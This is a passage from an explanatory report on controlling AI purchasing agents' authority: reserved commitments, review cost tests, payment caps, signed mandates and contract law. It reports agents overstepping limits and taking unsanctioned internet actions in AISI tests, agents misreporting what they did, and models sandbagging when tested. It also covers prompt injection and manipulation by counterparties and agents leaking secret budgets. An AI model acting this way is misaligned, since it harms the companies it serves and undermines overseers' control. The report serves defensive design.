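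To guard against invented statements, which a lower spending limit does not prevent, a company can require the agent to take its answers about rights and deadlines from approved text. It can also check the agent's messages against the log of its actions before sending them. Neither step would catch every false statement, but checking messages against the log would address the mismatch that Huyut found.

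### Manipulation by the counterparty

Counterparties can exploit an agent's tendency to believe or obey what they write. *Magentic Marketplace* added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. This included ordinary sales pressure, such as fake awards and alarming claims about competitors, and *prompt injection*, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted sales pressure but was partly vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models most likely to accept the first offer, so a model that resists manipulation can still be careless in other ways.

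Simple false claims can also mislead an agent. One Anthropic employee told Claudius that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief-executive agent, and Claudius believed it without evidence. Claudius then announced that a different employee had been elected chief executive of the shop, and the project's overseers had to restore the intended agent. An agent that accepts such claims might also believe a vendor who says the agent's manager has already approved a contract.

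In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, sellers got many buyer agents to reveal their budgets simply by asking, even though the agents had been told not to. The sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. A company would find it very hard to get out of such a purchase, because the price was within the limit it had given its agent.

A vendor that planted instructions in its messages, however, would struggle to claim that it reasonably believed the company had agreed, much like the customer who got a dealer's chatbot to offer a car for $1. But the company would first have to find the planted text and prove that it had affected the purchase. It is safer to apply the spending limit in a separate program that the vendor's messages can't influence.

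### Going beyond permission to finish a task

An agent may exceed a clear limit because doing so helps it complete its task. People sometimes call this "knowingly" exceeding scope, though what a program knows is uncertain. The agent's records can at least show whether it had access to the limit and took it into account.

The most detailed recent count comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found that 10 of them, about 8%, included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. There were 19 such actions in total, aimed at real people and organisations.

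Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI considered one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

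The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The paper describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which does not make clear whether the agents had treated them as part of the exercise.

The 8% figure does not apply to purchasing, because the agents were solving a hacking challenge, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. But the result shows that some of the most capable models of 2026 could go well beyond an assigned task, so companies can't assume that only older or smaller models do this.

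Newer models may exceed their instructions less often. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's capabilities and safety tests, OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This is OpenAI's own assessment, so a company that replaces the model behind its agent should still test whether the agent stays within its limits.

Pressure to meet a target might make violations more common, but the evidence is limited. Huyut told some agents that the bank was judging them on customer satisfaction and sales, and had customers threaten to move their accounts. Violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. Huyut notes that other researchers found larger effects when procurement agents faced financial incentives and pressure from managers.

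Clearer instructions may not help much if the agent has already been given a limit and exceeds it anyway. Suppose the procurement agent had noted both of its limits and still accepted the 36-month term because the vendor offered nothing shorter. Repeating the limits in its instructions would be a weak safeguard. The company could instead let the agent negotiate and draft the order, but not give it access to the login needed to accept contracts.

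## Which commitments should no agent make alone?

A company has to decide which commitments to treat as *reserved*, meaning that an AI agent may prepare them but only a person may make them. An agent without access to any signing account or purchasing login can do little more than write drafts, but one with access to all of them may commit the company to another $144,000 subscription, or to something much worse. The law already reserves tax returns, court papers and some other documents. For the rest, the company can look at six features of the commitment and then compare the cost of a human check with the loss it would prevent.

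### Six criteria

Whether an agent can make a commitment alone should depend more on how much the company could lose and not recover than on the price. An agent that orders $30,000 of ordinary laptops by mistake may cost the company only a few thousand dollars, because the company can return or resell them. But a company that guarantees a customer's $2 million loan may have to repay all of it, and a program that compares prices with a spending limit would approve the guarantee because signing it costs nothing.

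A right to cancel reduces the loss only if somebody uses it in time. If a contract allows cancellation within 14 days and the company checks its agent's purchases once a month, it will often find a bad purchase too late to cancel. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives entering into a contract as an example of an action that may be hard to reverse, because it triggers further obligations.

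A long commitment makes a mistake more expensive and stops the company from changing its plans. *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025) lists the decisions that executives at the British publisher Future plc may not take alone. The board must approve every lease of a fixed asset for five years or more, whatever the rent. A lease of three to five years needs approval only if the total rent reaches £2 million.

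Some commitments can hurt people outside the company. A candidate who receives a job offer may resign from their current job, and withdrawing the offer won't restore that job.

Other commitments are valuable only because a person vouches for them, as with a signed tax return. A lender may also want a finance director to vouch for the company's accounts, even if no law requires it.

The last criterion is how many copies of the agent could repeat the same error before anyone noticed, because an error that would be trivial once may be serious when repeated a thousand times.

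### What boards keep for themselves

Lists like Future's show how companies have answered a similar question about people. The amount at which decisions about a lawsuit go to the board varies widely. Under Sanderson Design Group's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026), the wallpaper company's directors decide whether to fight or settle a lawsuit once its potential costs exceed £50,000. The figure is €100,000 for costs and settlement together in Baltic Classifieds' *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board*, £0.5 million in PayPoint's *Matters Reserved for the Board*, and £12 million in the greeting-card seller Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026).

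A company can copy the way these lists combine amounts with categories, though not the amounts themselves. PZ Cussons' *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026) requires the soap maker's directors to approve borrowing, settlements and most guarantees above £5 million. They must also approve every announcement of financial results, and any contract outside the ordinary course of business that exposes the group to uncapped liability, whatever its price. Moonpig's threshold is £12 million for most purposes, but its board must approve non-audit work by the company's auditor once the fees pass £100,000 a year, presumably because large fees could compromise the auditor's independence.

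PZ Cussons and Moonpig also reserve the granting of unusual powers of attorney. The equivalent for an AI agent is the decision to give it a signing account or raise its limit. If an agent with administrative access could make that decision, it could give itself authority for everything else on the list.

These lists divide decisions among people, all of whom the company can dismiss or sue. An AI agent would rank far below the executives, so its limits would usually be in the thousands, not millions.

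IMDA's framework, by contrast, is about agents. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from Singapore's digital ministry, the government launched it at Davos in January 2026. IMDA published an expanded version in May. It recommends human approval for these kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, including any that may trigger liability;
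- irreversible actions;
- unusual behaviour, such as using a database unrelated to the agent's work;
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA sets no monetary thresholds for these approvals. Its approach centers on whether the company can undo an action, a factor that barely figures in the boards' lists. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every email. But IMDA also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, so a company that follows the framework still has to decide which emails need approval.

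The automation company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its IT department by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

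### The cost test

Human review pays for itself when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

d × p × L > c

Here d is the chance that the review catches an error, p is the chance that the agent has made one, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, the agent makes an error in 0.5% of orders, and each review costs $50. If an order could lose the company $144,000, review saves 0.8 × 0.005 × $144,000 = $576 on average, which is well above its cost. If the order could lose only $200, review saves $0.80. Review breaks even at a possible loss of $12,500, not far above the $10,000 limit in our example.

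The 0.5% rate is only an assumption. The tests described earlier found both lower and much higher rates. At 5%, the break-even point falls to $1,250.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version of this test, which assumes that review always prevents the loss and so compares p with c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review and notes that reviewers can introduce new ones.

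The value of d matters a lot. If a tired reviewer catches only 5% of errors, reviewing the $144,000 order saves $36, which is less than the review costs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, explains how reviewers come to miss so many errors. People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, accept suggestions even when they are wrong, and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

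IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent makes few mistakes. To find out which, a company could occasionally plant a bad order and see whether the reviewer catches it.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may stop checking when it expects few errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts in 540 separate sessions. The prompt said that a lookup would take three minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. In nearly every session, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything close to that rate. A company that tells such a reviewer only that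 errors are rare may get no checking at all, even of an order that could do serious damage.

In a 20-case comparison from the same work, a cheaper model plus a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, and no errors got through either way. The sample is small, but the result suggests that money can sometimes be better spent on a better agent than on review.

The test treats 25,000 losses of $200 the same as a single loss of $5 million, although the single loss might bankrupt the company. It also counts only the losses that the company chooses to include, so L may leave out the loss to the candidate who resigned from another job. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the test alone when deciding whether to let an agent sign guarantees or offer jobs.

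### Errors that repeat

L has to include everything the error costs before someone stops it. The agent described earlier got stuck in a loop and bought a $100 chair 1,000 times. If L counts only one chair, the purchase looks too small to review, because review would save only $0.40. If nobody would notice until the thousandth chair, L is $100,000 and review would save $400.

Having the agent stop and ask a person when the total reaches a set amount takes less work than reviewing every chair. Boards use totals in the same way. Future's directors must approve any asset purchase above £250,000, and any purchases that together exceed £1 million between board meetings. Moonpig adds up "a series of related commitments" before comparing the sum with its £12 million limit.

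A limit on an agent's total commitments should cover all its copies combined. A company that runs 40 copies, each with a daily limit of $10,000, has authorised $400,000 a day. Copies with the same model and instructions would probably all misread a renewal clause in the same way, whereas 40 human buyers would tend to make different mistakes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related effect, in which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. At 80%, the company should review almost all actions, and above 100%, all of them. These shares depend on how fast errors spread, which a real company would have to guess. Still, the model gives a reason to review a sample of small purchases, even if none would justify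 review individually. Dayos similarly checks a selection of its password resets every two weeks.

An agent can also repeat a wrong statement to many customers. Air Canada owed one customer C$650.88 in damages for its chatbot's wrong answer, so the same answer to 10,000 customers in his position would cost about C$6.5 million. A podcast summary from Consumer Finance Monitor raises the possibility of class actions over errors that AI agents repeat across thousands or even millions of transactions.

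### Sorting the commitments

The table applies these criteria to a medium-sized company like the one in our example. "Person only" means a person checks the facts and makes the commitment personally, though an agent may help with research and drafting. "Agent drafts, person approves" means the agent may prepare and send the document, but a person must approve the final text. Commitments under either heading are reserved.

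| Commitment | Who may make it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified filing, such as a tax return | Person only | Personal assurance, which the law often requires |
| Statement to investors about results or forecasts | Person only | Many outsiders rely on it, and a correction may come too late |
| Guarantee of another party's debt | Person only | The loss can be far larger than the price |
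| New loan, or a charge over the company's assets | Person only | Size, duration, and the lender's rights if the company defaults |
| Higher limit or new signing account for an agent | Person only | It weakens the other controls |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | Agent drafts, person approves | The company usually can't reopen it |
| Exclusivity term | Agent drafts, person approves | It shuts out other suppliers or customers, often for years |
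| Employment offer | Agent drafts, person approves | The candidate may give up another job |
| Purchase or renewal for more than 12 months | Agent drafts, person approves | Duration |
| Waiver of a substantial debt or contractual right | Agent drafts, person approves | The other side may act on it, and then the company can't retract it |
| Renewal for up to 12 months at a similar price | Agent acts within limits | The company already knows the supplier and the cost |
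| Purchase under $10,000 over its whole term, from an approved vendor | Agent acts within limits | Modest loss |
| Small purchase of returnable goods | Agent acts within limits | Tiny loss, but copies can repeat it, so the total needs a cap |
| Refund that written policy already allows | Agent acts within limits | A person has approved the rule |
| Booking with free cancellation | Agent acts freely | Easy to undo |
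| Request for a quotation | Agent acts freely | It commits nobody |
| Confirmation that a document has arrived | Agent acts freely | It accepts none of the document's terms |

Several of these rows need exceptions. PZ Cussons excludes ordinary withdrawals under existing loan facilities from its borrowing limit, and an agent could reasonably make them up to a cap. Moonpig excludes guarantees of its own products. A $50 credit to an unhappy customer is technically a settlement, but it should be grouped with refunds.

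Employment offers could arguably go under "person only". X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, keeps people in charge of both shortlisting and final selection. An agent can draft the offer letter safely enough if a person has really chosen the candidate, but a person's approval of the letter is a weak check if the agent made that choice too.

Approval works only if it covers the version the agent sends. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that an approval may apply to an earlier version. Suppose a manager approves a 12-month renewal, the vendor offers only 36 months, and the agent changes the number and accepts. The approval on file is then for a different contract from the one the agent accepted. Any change to the text should cancel the approval.

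### Does a good record justify dropping the review?

An agent that completes 1,000 purchases without a mistake may still have a failure rate above zero, so its record doesn't prove that its manager can stop reviewing purchases. Under the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, if something hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical studies in which no patient had a particular side effect.

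For 1,000 clean purchases, the upper limit is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the record doesn't establish that. On a $5 million commitment, a rate of 0.3% means an expected loss of $15,000, so with d at 80%, a review would be worth up to $12,000.

A company could justify dropping a $50 review of that $5 million commitment only if the agent's error rate were below 1 in 80,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 240,000 trials without an error, and few companies will ever make that many commitments of that size.

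The record is much more useful for small purchases. A $50 review of a $200 order would pay for itself only if the agent made errors in more than 31% of orders, and 20 clean orders make such a high rate very unlikely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds a similar pattern in safety tests. It takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate, but 520 clean trials barely help to distinguish a rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000.

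These calculations all assume that the trials resemble the commitment the company now wants to stop reviewing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for agents with dangerous capabilities hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. For purchasing, the assumption most likely to fail is that p stays the same as L grows.

An agent might never make a mistake below $100,000 but make one in 10% of larger deals. Its record over a thousand small purchases would be perfect, but the expected loss on a $5 million commitment would be $500,000 instead of $15,000. An agent with hidden aims might behave this way deliberately, waiting until a breach was worth the risk of discovery. Kaur cites evidence that models can underperform on purpose when they detect a test. An agent without hidden aims might also make more errors in larger deals, because the contracts are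 longer, their clauses are less familiar, and the other side has more to gain from manipulating the agent.

A good record can also make the review worse. IMDA notes that people are especially likely to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably, so d may fall just as the agent starts to receive larger deals. The record covers only one version of the agent, so the company should start counting again if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

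### The case against reservation

People exceed their authority too, as Edison's agent did when he promised singers unconditional payment. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* (2026) estimates how often people make mistakes when following safety rules. The rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 for six rules and reaches about 24% for one emergency procedure. These figures are inputs to a model of emergencies, so they are weak evidence about purchasing managers, but they are a reminder that the people who would act in place of an AI agent also make mistakes.

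The fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job. If a human buyer makes mistakes in 1% of orders and the agent in 0.5%, giving the orders back to the buyer would double the errors. Reviewing the agent's orders would instead reduce errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of them (d = 80%), the rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

Automated trading, which opponents of reservation can also cite, supports letting software act within limits more than letting it act freely. Firms there already accept binding contracts that nobody has read, as in the *Quoine* case. But in August 2012, a faulty software update at the US broker Knight Capital caused millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. US rules already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset credit or capital limits. Traders also deal in standard products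 that have a market price and, unlike a three-year exclusivity clause, can often be resold within minutes.

The strongest practical objection to review is the time it takes. If an agent places 500 orders a day and each review takes three minutes, the company needs 25 hours of review a day, or more than three full-time employees. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for the harm from delaying other work while a reviewer checks a draft. The greater that harm, the riskier a draft has to be before it is worth reviewing.

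Too much review may make a company less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 checks and then became steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check all 125 of a coding agent's proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tired rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. But someone who has just approved 400 orders for printer paper could plausibly approve the next one without reading it.

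This is a good argument against reviewing everything, but a much weaker one against reserving a few commitments for human review. If 10 of the 500 orders exceed the $12,500 break-even point, three-minute reviews of those ten take half an hour. A more thorough review costing $50 would last 50 minutes at $60 an hour, so one employee could do all ten in a little over eight hours.

### Four rival rules

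The simplest rule is to reserve whole categories of commitment for the principal. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that agents should leave authority over agreements and commitments with their users. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, would let them take low-risk, reversible actions automatically but require explicit confirmation for anything that carries a real-world commitment. *Never the Number* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes but never which one it carries out.

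Fixed categories don't depend on anybody's estimate of p, and an agent can't get around them by splitting a large order. But one category can contain very different commitments. Under the AgenticOS rule, an agent would probably need confirmation to buy a box of pens. *From Grind to Grasp* avoids this problem by letting agents work within a mandate the user has approved and refer only the commitments beyond it. In practice, this is close to having limits.

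Supporters of value thresholds would define those limits by the amount at stake. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each action, and proposes that an agent should need greater confidence in its authority as the stakes rise. In one of IMDA's case studies, a single approval covers many payments. Before each monthly payroll at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director authorises the records that the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer.

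Thresholds are easy to apply, but the price is a poor guide to the possible loss, as the guarantee shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent ask a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over budget. That rule would catch more mistakes, but the guide counts all purchases and emails as irreversible, so the rule could easily lead to the 25 hours of review again.

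Other companies expect to give their agents more freedom over time. Dayos says it will reconsider which tasks to bar its agent from as safeguards improve. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, and expects to drop this check as the agent becomes more reliable. Human employees gain authority in much the same way, and a company that never relaxes its rules will keep paying for reviews that find nothing.

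Earned autonomy works well for renewals and small purchases because the record contains many similar cases. To extend it to larger ones, a company could raise the limit in steps and review the results at each level. If it doubled a $10,000 limit at each step, it would pass $5 million after nine steps. This would limit the loss at each step, but the company would have very few deals to learn from by the later steps.

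A company could also reserve nothing and rely on liability and insurance. It knows its own business better than whoever writes a general list, and it has a reason to choose sensible controls if it pays for its agent's mistakes. An insurer could charge more where the controls are weak. This is reasonable for losses that money can repair and the company can afford. It does less to protect the candidate who has resigned from a job, or a creditor whose claim exceeds the company's assets. Existing policies also may not cover an unwanted contract. The boards of Future and Moonpig also reserve decisions about their overall level of insurance, so even a company that relied on insurance would probably want a person to decide how much of the risk to keep.

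## How can limits on an agent's authority be made to hold against outsiders?

The procurement agent's limits of $10,000 an order and 12 months were in its instructions, which the vendor couldn't see. Such instructions don't restrain the vendor, and the tests described earlier show that they sometimes fail to restrain the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of control "one-sided". A company can write a strict prompt or block some of an agent's tools without the other side learning what the agent is allowed to do.

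A company can make a limit on its agent's authority hold against a vendor in two ways. It can remove the agent's technical ability to make the commitment, which works even if the vendor doesn't know about the limit. Or it can tell the vendor about the limit, so that the vendor can't reasonably rely on an order that exceeds it. Notice usually doesn't stop the agent from writing "we accept", but it gives the company a much stronger defense if the vendor demands payment.

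### Separating drafting from sending

The simplest control is to keep the passwords for signing services and vendor accounts out of the agent's reach, because it can't accept a contract through an account it can't open. The company also has to check for indirect routes into those accounts. If the agent can read the mailbox that receives password-reset links, it can probably get into the vendor account anyway.

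Restricting the signing tool does little if the agent can still accept a contract by email, so the company can let it write messages but not send them. A separate program holds the sending credential and sends a message only after a person approves it or it passes a fixed rule. Chat windows, web forms and purchasing APIs need the same controls.

A purchasing agent has to send messages to be of much use, so the company could let it send fixed forms, such as a request for a quotation in which it fills in only the product and quantity, and have a person read any free text before it goes out. Scanning free text for words of acceptance is a weaker control, because a program will easily catch "agreed" but may miss "let's get started on Monday".

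### Payment caps outside the model

A spending cap is also safer in a separate program than in a prompt. South and colleagues describe a user who gives an agent their card details and tells it to book a flight within a budget. The budget then holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks the model. South and colleagues would prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces the limit itself.

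A cap can still fail if it limits only the size of each order. If a program refuses any order above $10,000, an agent can still place 15 orders of $9,600 and spend $144,000. The *Payment Mandate* in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, has separate settings for single payments and total spending. Its "amount range" checks one payment at a time, so all 15 would pass. Its "budget" adds each payment to a running total, so with a budget of $10,000, the first order would leave $400 and the second would fail.

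The running total has to cover all of the agent's spending. If the company issued 15 authorisations with a $10,000 budget each, all 15 orders would go through again. The payments company Dakota guards against a similar problem. Its system allows a separate budget for each payee, so a customer who adds a payee must also have a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments.

Confusing cents with dollars is another risk. AP2's description of the amount range specifies whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. A $10,000 limit is 1,000,000 cents, and a program that read that figure as dollars would allow $1 million.

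Even a correct budget limits only what the company pays, not what it owes under the contract. If an agent with a $10,000 budget signs a 36-month contract at $4,000 a month, the first two charges would go through and the third would fail. The vendor could then claim the remaining 34 months, or $136,000.

A payment cap can hold against the company's bank, which is also an outsider. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note from the US law firm Goodwin, explains the rule for commercial payment orders in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company could therefore agree with its bank that the company's treasurer must release any payment above $10,000, and it would have a strong objection if the bank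 skipped that step. But if the agent's own login satisfies the procedure, the company will usually bear the loss from an unauthorised payment.

### Release by a named person

The person who releases a commitment should hold a credential the agent can't use. The control then depends on what that person sees and how carefully they read it.

The agent often writes the approval request. For the subscription, it might write, "Software for the design team, $4,000 a month, within limit." This leaves out the 36-month term, so a manager who sees only that sentence has no reason to refuse. The approval could still bind the company, as in the *Motors Liquidation* case.

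AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "Trusted Surface", a screen on which the user sees and approves the deal. Ordinary code must run this screen, with no language model involved. A company could similarly have a program extract the contract length and total price from the vendor's document and display them beside the agent's summary. The draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which an individual submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a portable record in which a person's signature covers one exact action. If the agent changed the contract length from 12 months to 36 after the person approved it, the signature would no longer match.

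A signed approval doesn't prove that the approver read the terms. Reviewers grow careless, and a habitual click produces the same signed record as a careful one. A company could instead make the approver type the total price and end date. It would be hard to type "$144,000" without noticing it, although a busy manager might paste it.

Goodwin suggests pausing purchases that involve an unusual merchant, an atypical amount or a new payment method. The firm acknowledges that making users review every merchant's terms before each purchase would reduce risk further but make the product less attractive.

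### Telling the vendor before the deal

A useful notice names the people who can bind the company and states that messages from the agent's address are not acceptances. It should also give limits on each order, contract length, and total spending over a period. A notice that mentions only "$10,000 an order" could backfire, because 15 orders of $9,600 would all appear to be within the agent's authority.

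Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an outsider has notice of a fact if it knows the fact, has reason to know it, or has received an effective notification. A letter stating the agent's limit, sent to the vendor's contracts department before the first order, should meet this test. A line in grey type under an email signature may not, especially if the buying company's human buyers use the same footer and regularly exceed the limit.

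The notice may also reach only the vendor's own AI agent, and a court that followed *Quoine* might consider only what people at the vendor knew. A company can avoid the argument that no one at the vendor knew of the limits by having an employee there acknowledge them.

The agent's messages can also include the words "subject to written approval by our purchasing director". Such a message is normally neither an offer nor an acceptance. A program outside the model should add the words, since the agent might omit them.

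Courts don't always treat such a phrase as decisive. In *Winston v. Mediafare* (1985), a US appeals court applying New York law considered whether a party had expressly reserved the right not to be bound without a signed document, whether anyone had started to perform, whether any terms remained open, and whether such deals are usually in writing. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a supplier and a dairy company had negotiated on the basis that their contract would take effect only when both signed it. They never signed it, but the supplier carried out the work and the dairy company paid much of the price. The UK Supreme Court held that they had waived the condition by their conduct.

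A reservation can therefore lose its effect over time. If the company uses software for months after a "subject to approval" email, or regularly honours the agent's unapproved orders, the vendor can argue that the approval no longer matters.

### Framework agreements and the European draft terms

The most reliable notice of an agent's limits is one that the vendor has signed. In a *framework agreement*, two companies settle the rules for their later deals, including who can bind each of them. It might provide that only a purchase order signed by one of two named managers commits the buyer. The agreement should also restrict who can amend it, because otherwise the agent might click to accept new vendor terms that replace it.

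The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are developing terms for this purpose. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, published a working draft dated 28 May that the institute has not adopted. The terms bind only companies that put them in a contract. Under the draft:

- The parties agree which automated systems they may use, for example by listing them or setting technical requirements.
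- Each party must set its system's parameters to match those in the contract, and warrants that it has done so.
- Neither party may challenge a deal solely because no person supervised the system.
- Each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions, with an optional exception for "unexpected outcomes".

The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the parameters or purposes in the parties' contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that deviates from the parameters a user has set in accordance with the contract. If the framework agreement stated the limits of $10,000 and 12 months, the subscription would clearly meet the first definition. Under the third, a limit in the user's settings could be effective even against a vendor that had never seen the figure, because the vendor had agreed to let such settings count.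 A careful vendor would probably refuse that definition or ask to see the settings.

The parties must also choose how the exception works. In one version it applies automatically, while in another the company must object promptly and the vendor must agree to release it. A vendor expecting $144,000 has little reason to agree. Two versions require prompt notice that the company doesn't want to be bound, but only one of them states that late notice forfeits the exception.

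The company could escape the subscription and still owe the vendor money. If it had never entered the 12-month limit in its agent's settings, it would have broken its own warranty, and the vendor might claim its wasted costs. Replacing the agent with a system the contract doesn't allow could also make the company liable. Under one option, it would have to compensate the vendor for any resulting losses and may lose the exception for unexpected outcomes.

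### How machine-readable authority works

A framework agreement is impractical for a one-off purchase from a stranger. South and colleagues instead propose *authenticated delegation*, which attaches the agent's authority to the transaction in a form the other side's software can check. The other side can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that people already use to let an app read their calendar or log in with an existing account.

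Google's AP2 and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) apply a similar idea to purchases. Both rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the record has changed. A purchase that an agent makes while the user is away goes roughly like this:

1. **Issue.** A bank or other provider links the user's identity and payment card to a key on the user's device. In Mastercard's design, this credential lasts about a year.
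2. **Set the limits.** The user approves the agent's limits and signs them with the device key. AP2 calls the signed record an *open mandate*. It includes the agent's own public key, so another program can't use it.
3. **Make the purchase.** The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs a record of the order. The agent then signs a *closed mandate* for that order. A *hash*, a short code calculated from the order's contents, ties the two together, so any later change to the order would show.
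4. **Check.** The merchant traces the signatures back to the user and compares the order with the limits. The payment provider makes a separate check before it releases the payment credential. Under AP2, ordinary code has to do both checks.
5. **Record.** Each side issues a signed receipt showing whether it accepted or rejected the mandate.
6. **End the authority.** The mandate expires, or the user revokes it.

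Revocation is the least certain step. *SD-JWT VC* (2025), an IETF draft standard for credentials of this type, lets a checker ask a status service whether a credential is still valid but doesn't require it. A merchant that doesn't ask will go by the expiry date. In Mastercard's design, the agent's signature lasts about five minutes, but the user's limits can remain valid for 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent can keep signing new purchases in that time. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

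### What a mandate proves

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer presents Verifiable Intent as proof of what the user authorised. The signatures show which key approved which limits and whether an order met the limits that software can check, but not whether an employee who signed for a company had authority to do so. If a junior clerk without that authority signs a mandate for $1 million, it will still pass every technical check.

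Mastercard's software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. It treats the product's name, brand, colour and size only as information, so a user who wrote "12-month plan" in a product description would not have set an enforceable limit on the contract's length. AP2's standard payment limits cover amounts, dates, payees and repeated payments, but not the length of a contract. Developers can define new limits, but the merchant's software has to support them.

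Some requirements are too obvious for anyone to write down. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Similarly, PYMNTS notes that setting a $3,000 holiday budget doesn't mean consenting to a non-refundable fare.

AP2's privacy rules can also keep a merchant from learning about a limit that a company wants it to know. The agent shows the merchant a *checkout mandate*, which covers the goods, but sends the *payment mandate* to the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. A budget in the payment mandate can stop a payment without the merchant seeing the figure. The company could argue that the processor was acting for the merchant, so the merchant should be treated as knowing what the processor knew, but it would be safer to put the limit in the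 checkout mandate as well.

The legal question is much simpler if the merchant received the limit. A merchant whose software had read "no term over 12 months" could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent had authority to accept a 36-month term. AP2 requires the merchant to reject such an order, so a merchant that followed the protocol would not have made the contract.

Both systems are at an early stage. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent as a draft in March 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 will be standardised further at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Neither system covers a vendor that accepts orders by ordinary email.

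### The Legal Context Protocol

A mandate records what the buyer authorised but not which terms the seller offered. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* announced a standard for those terms on 24 June 2026. The association manages the standard with the technology company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google and IBM.

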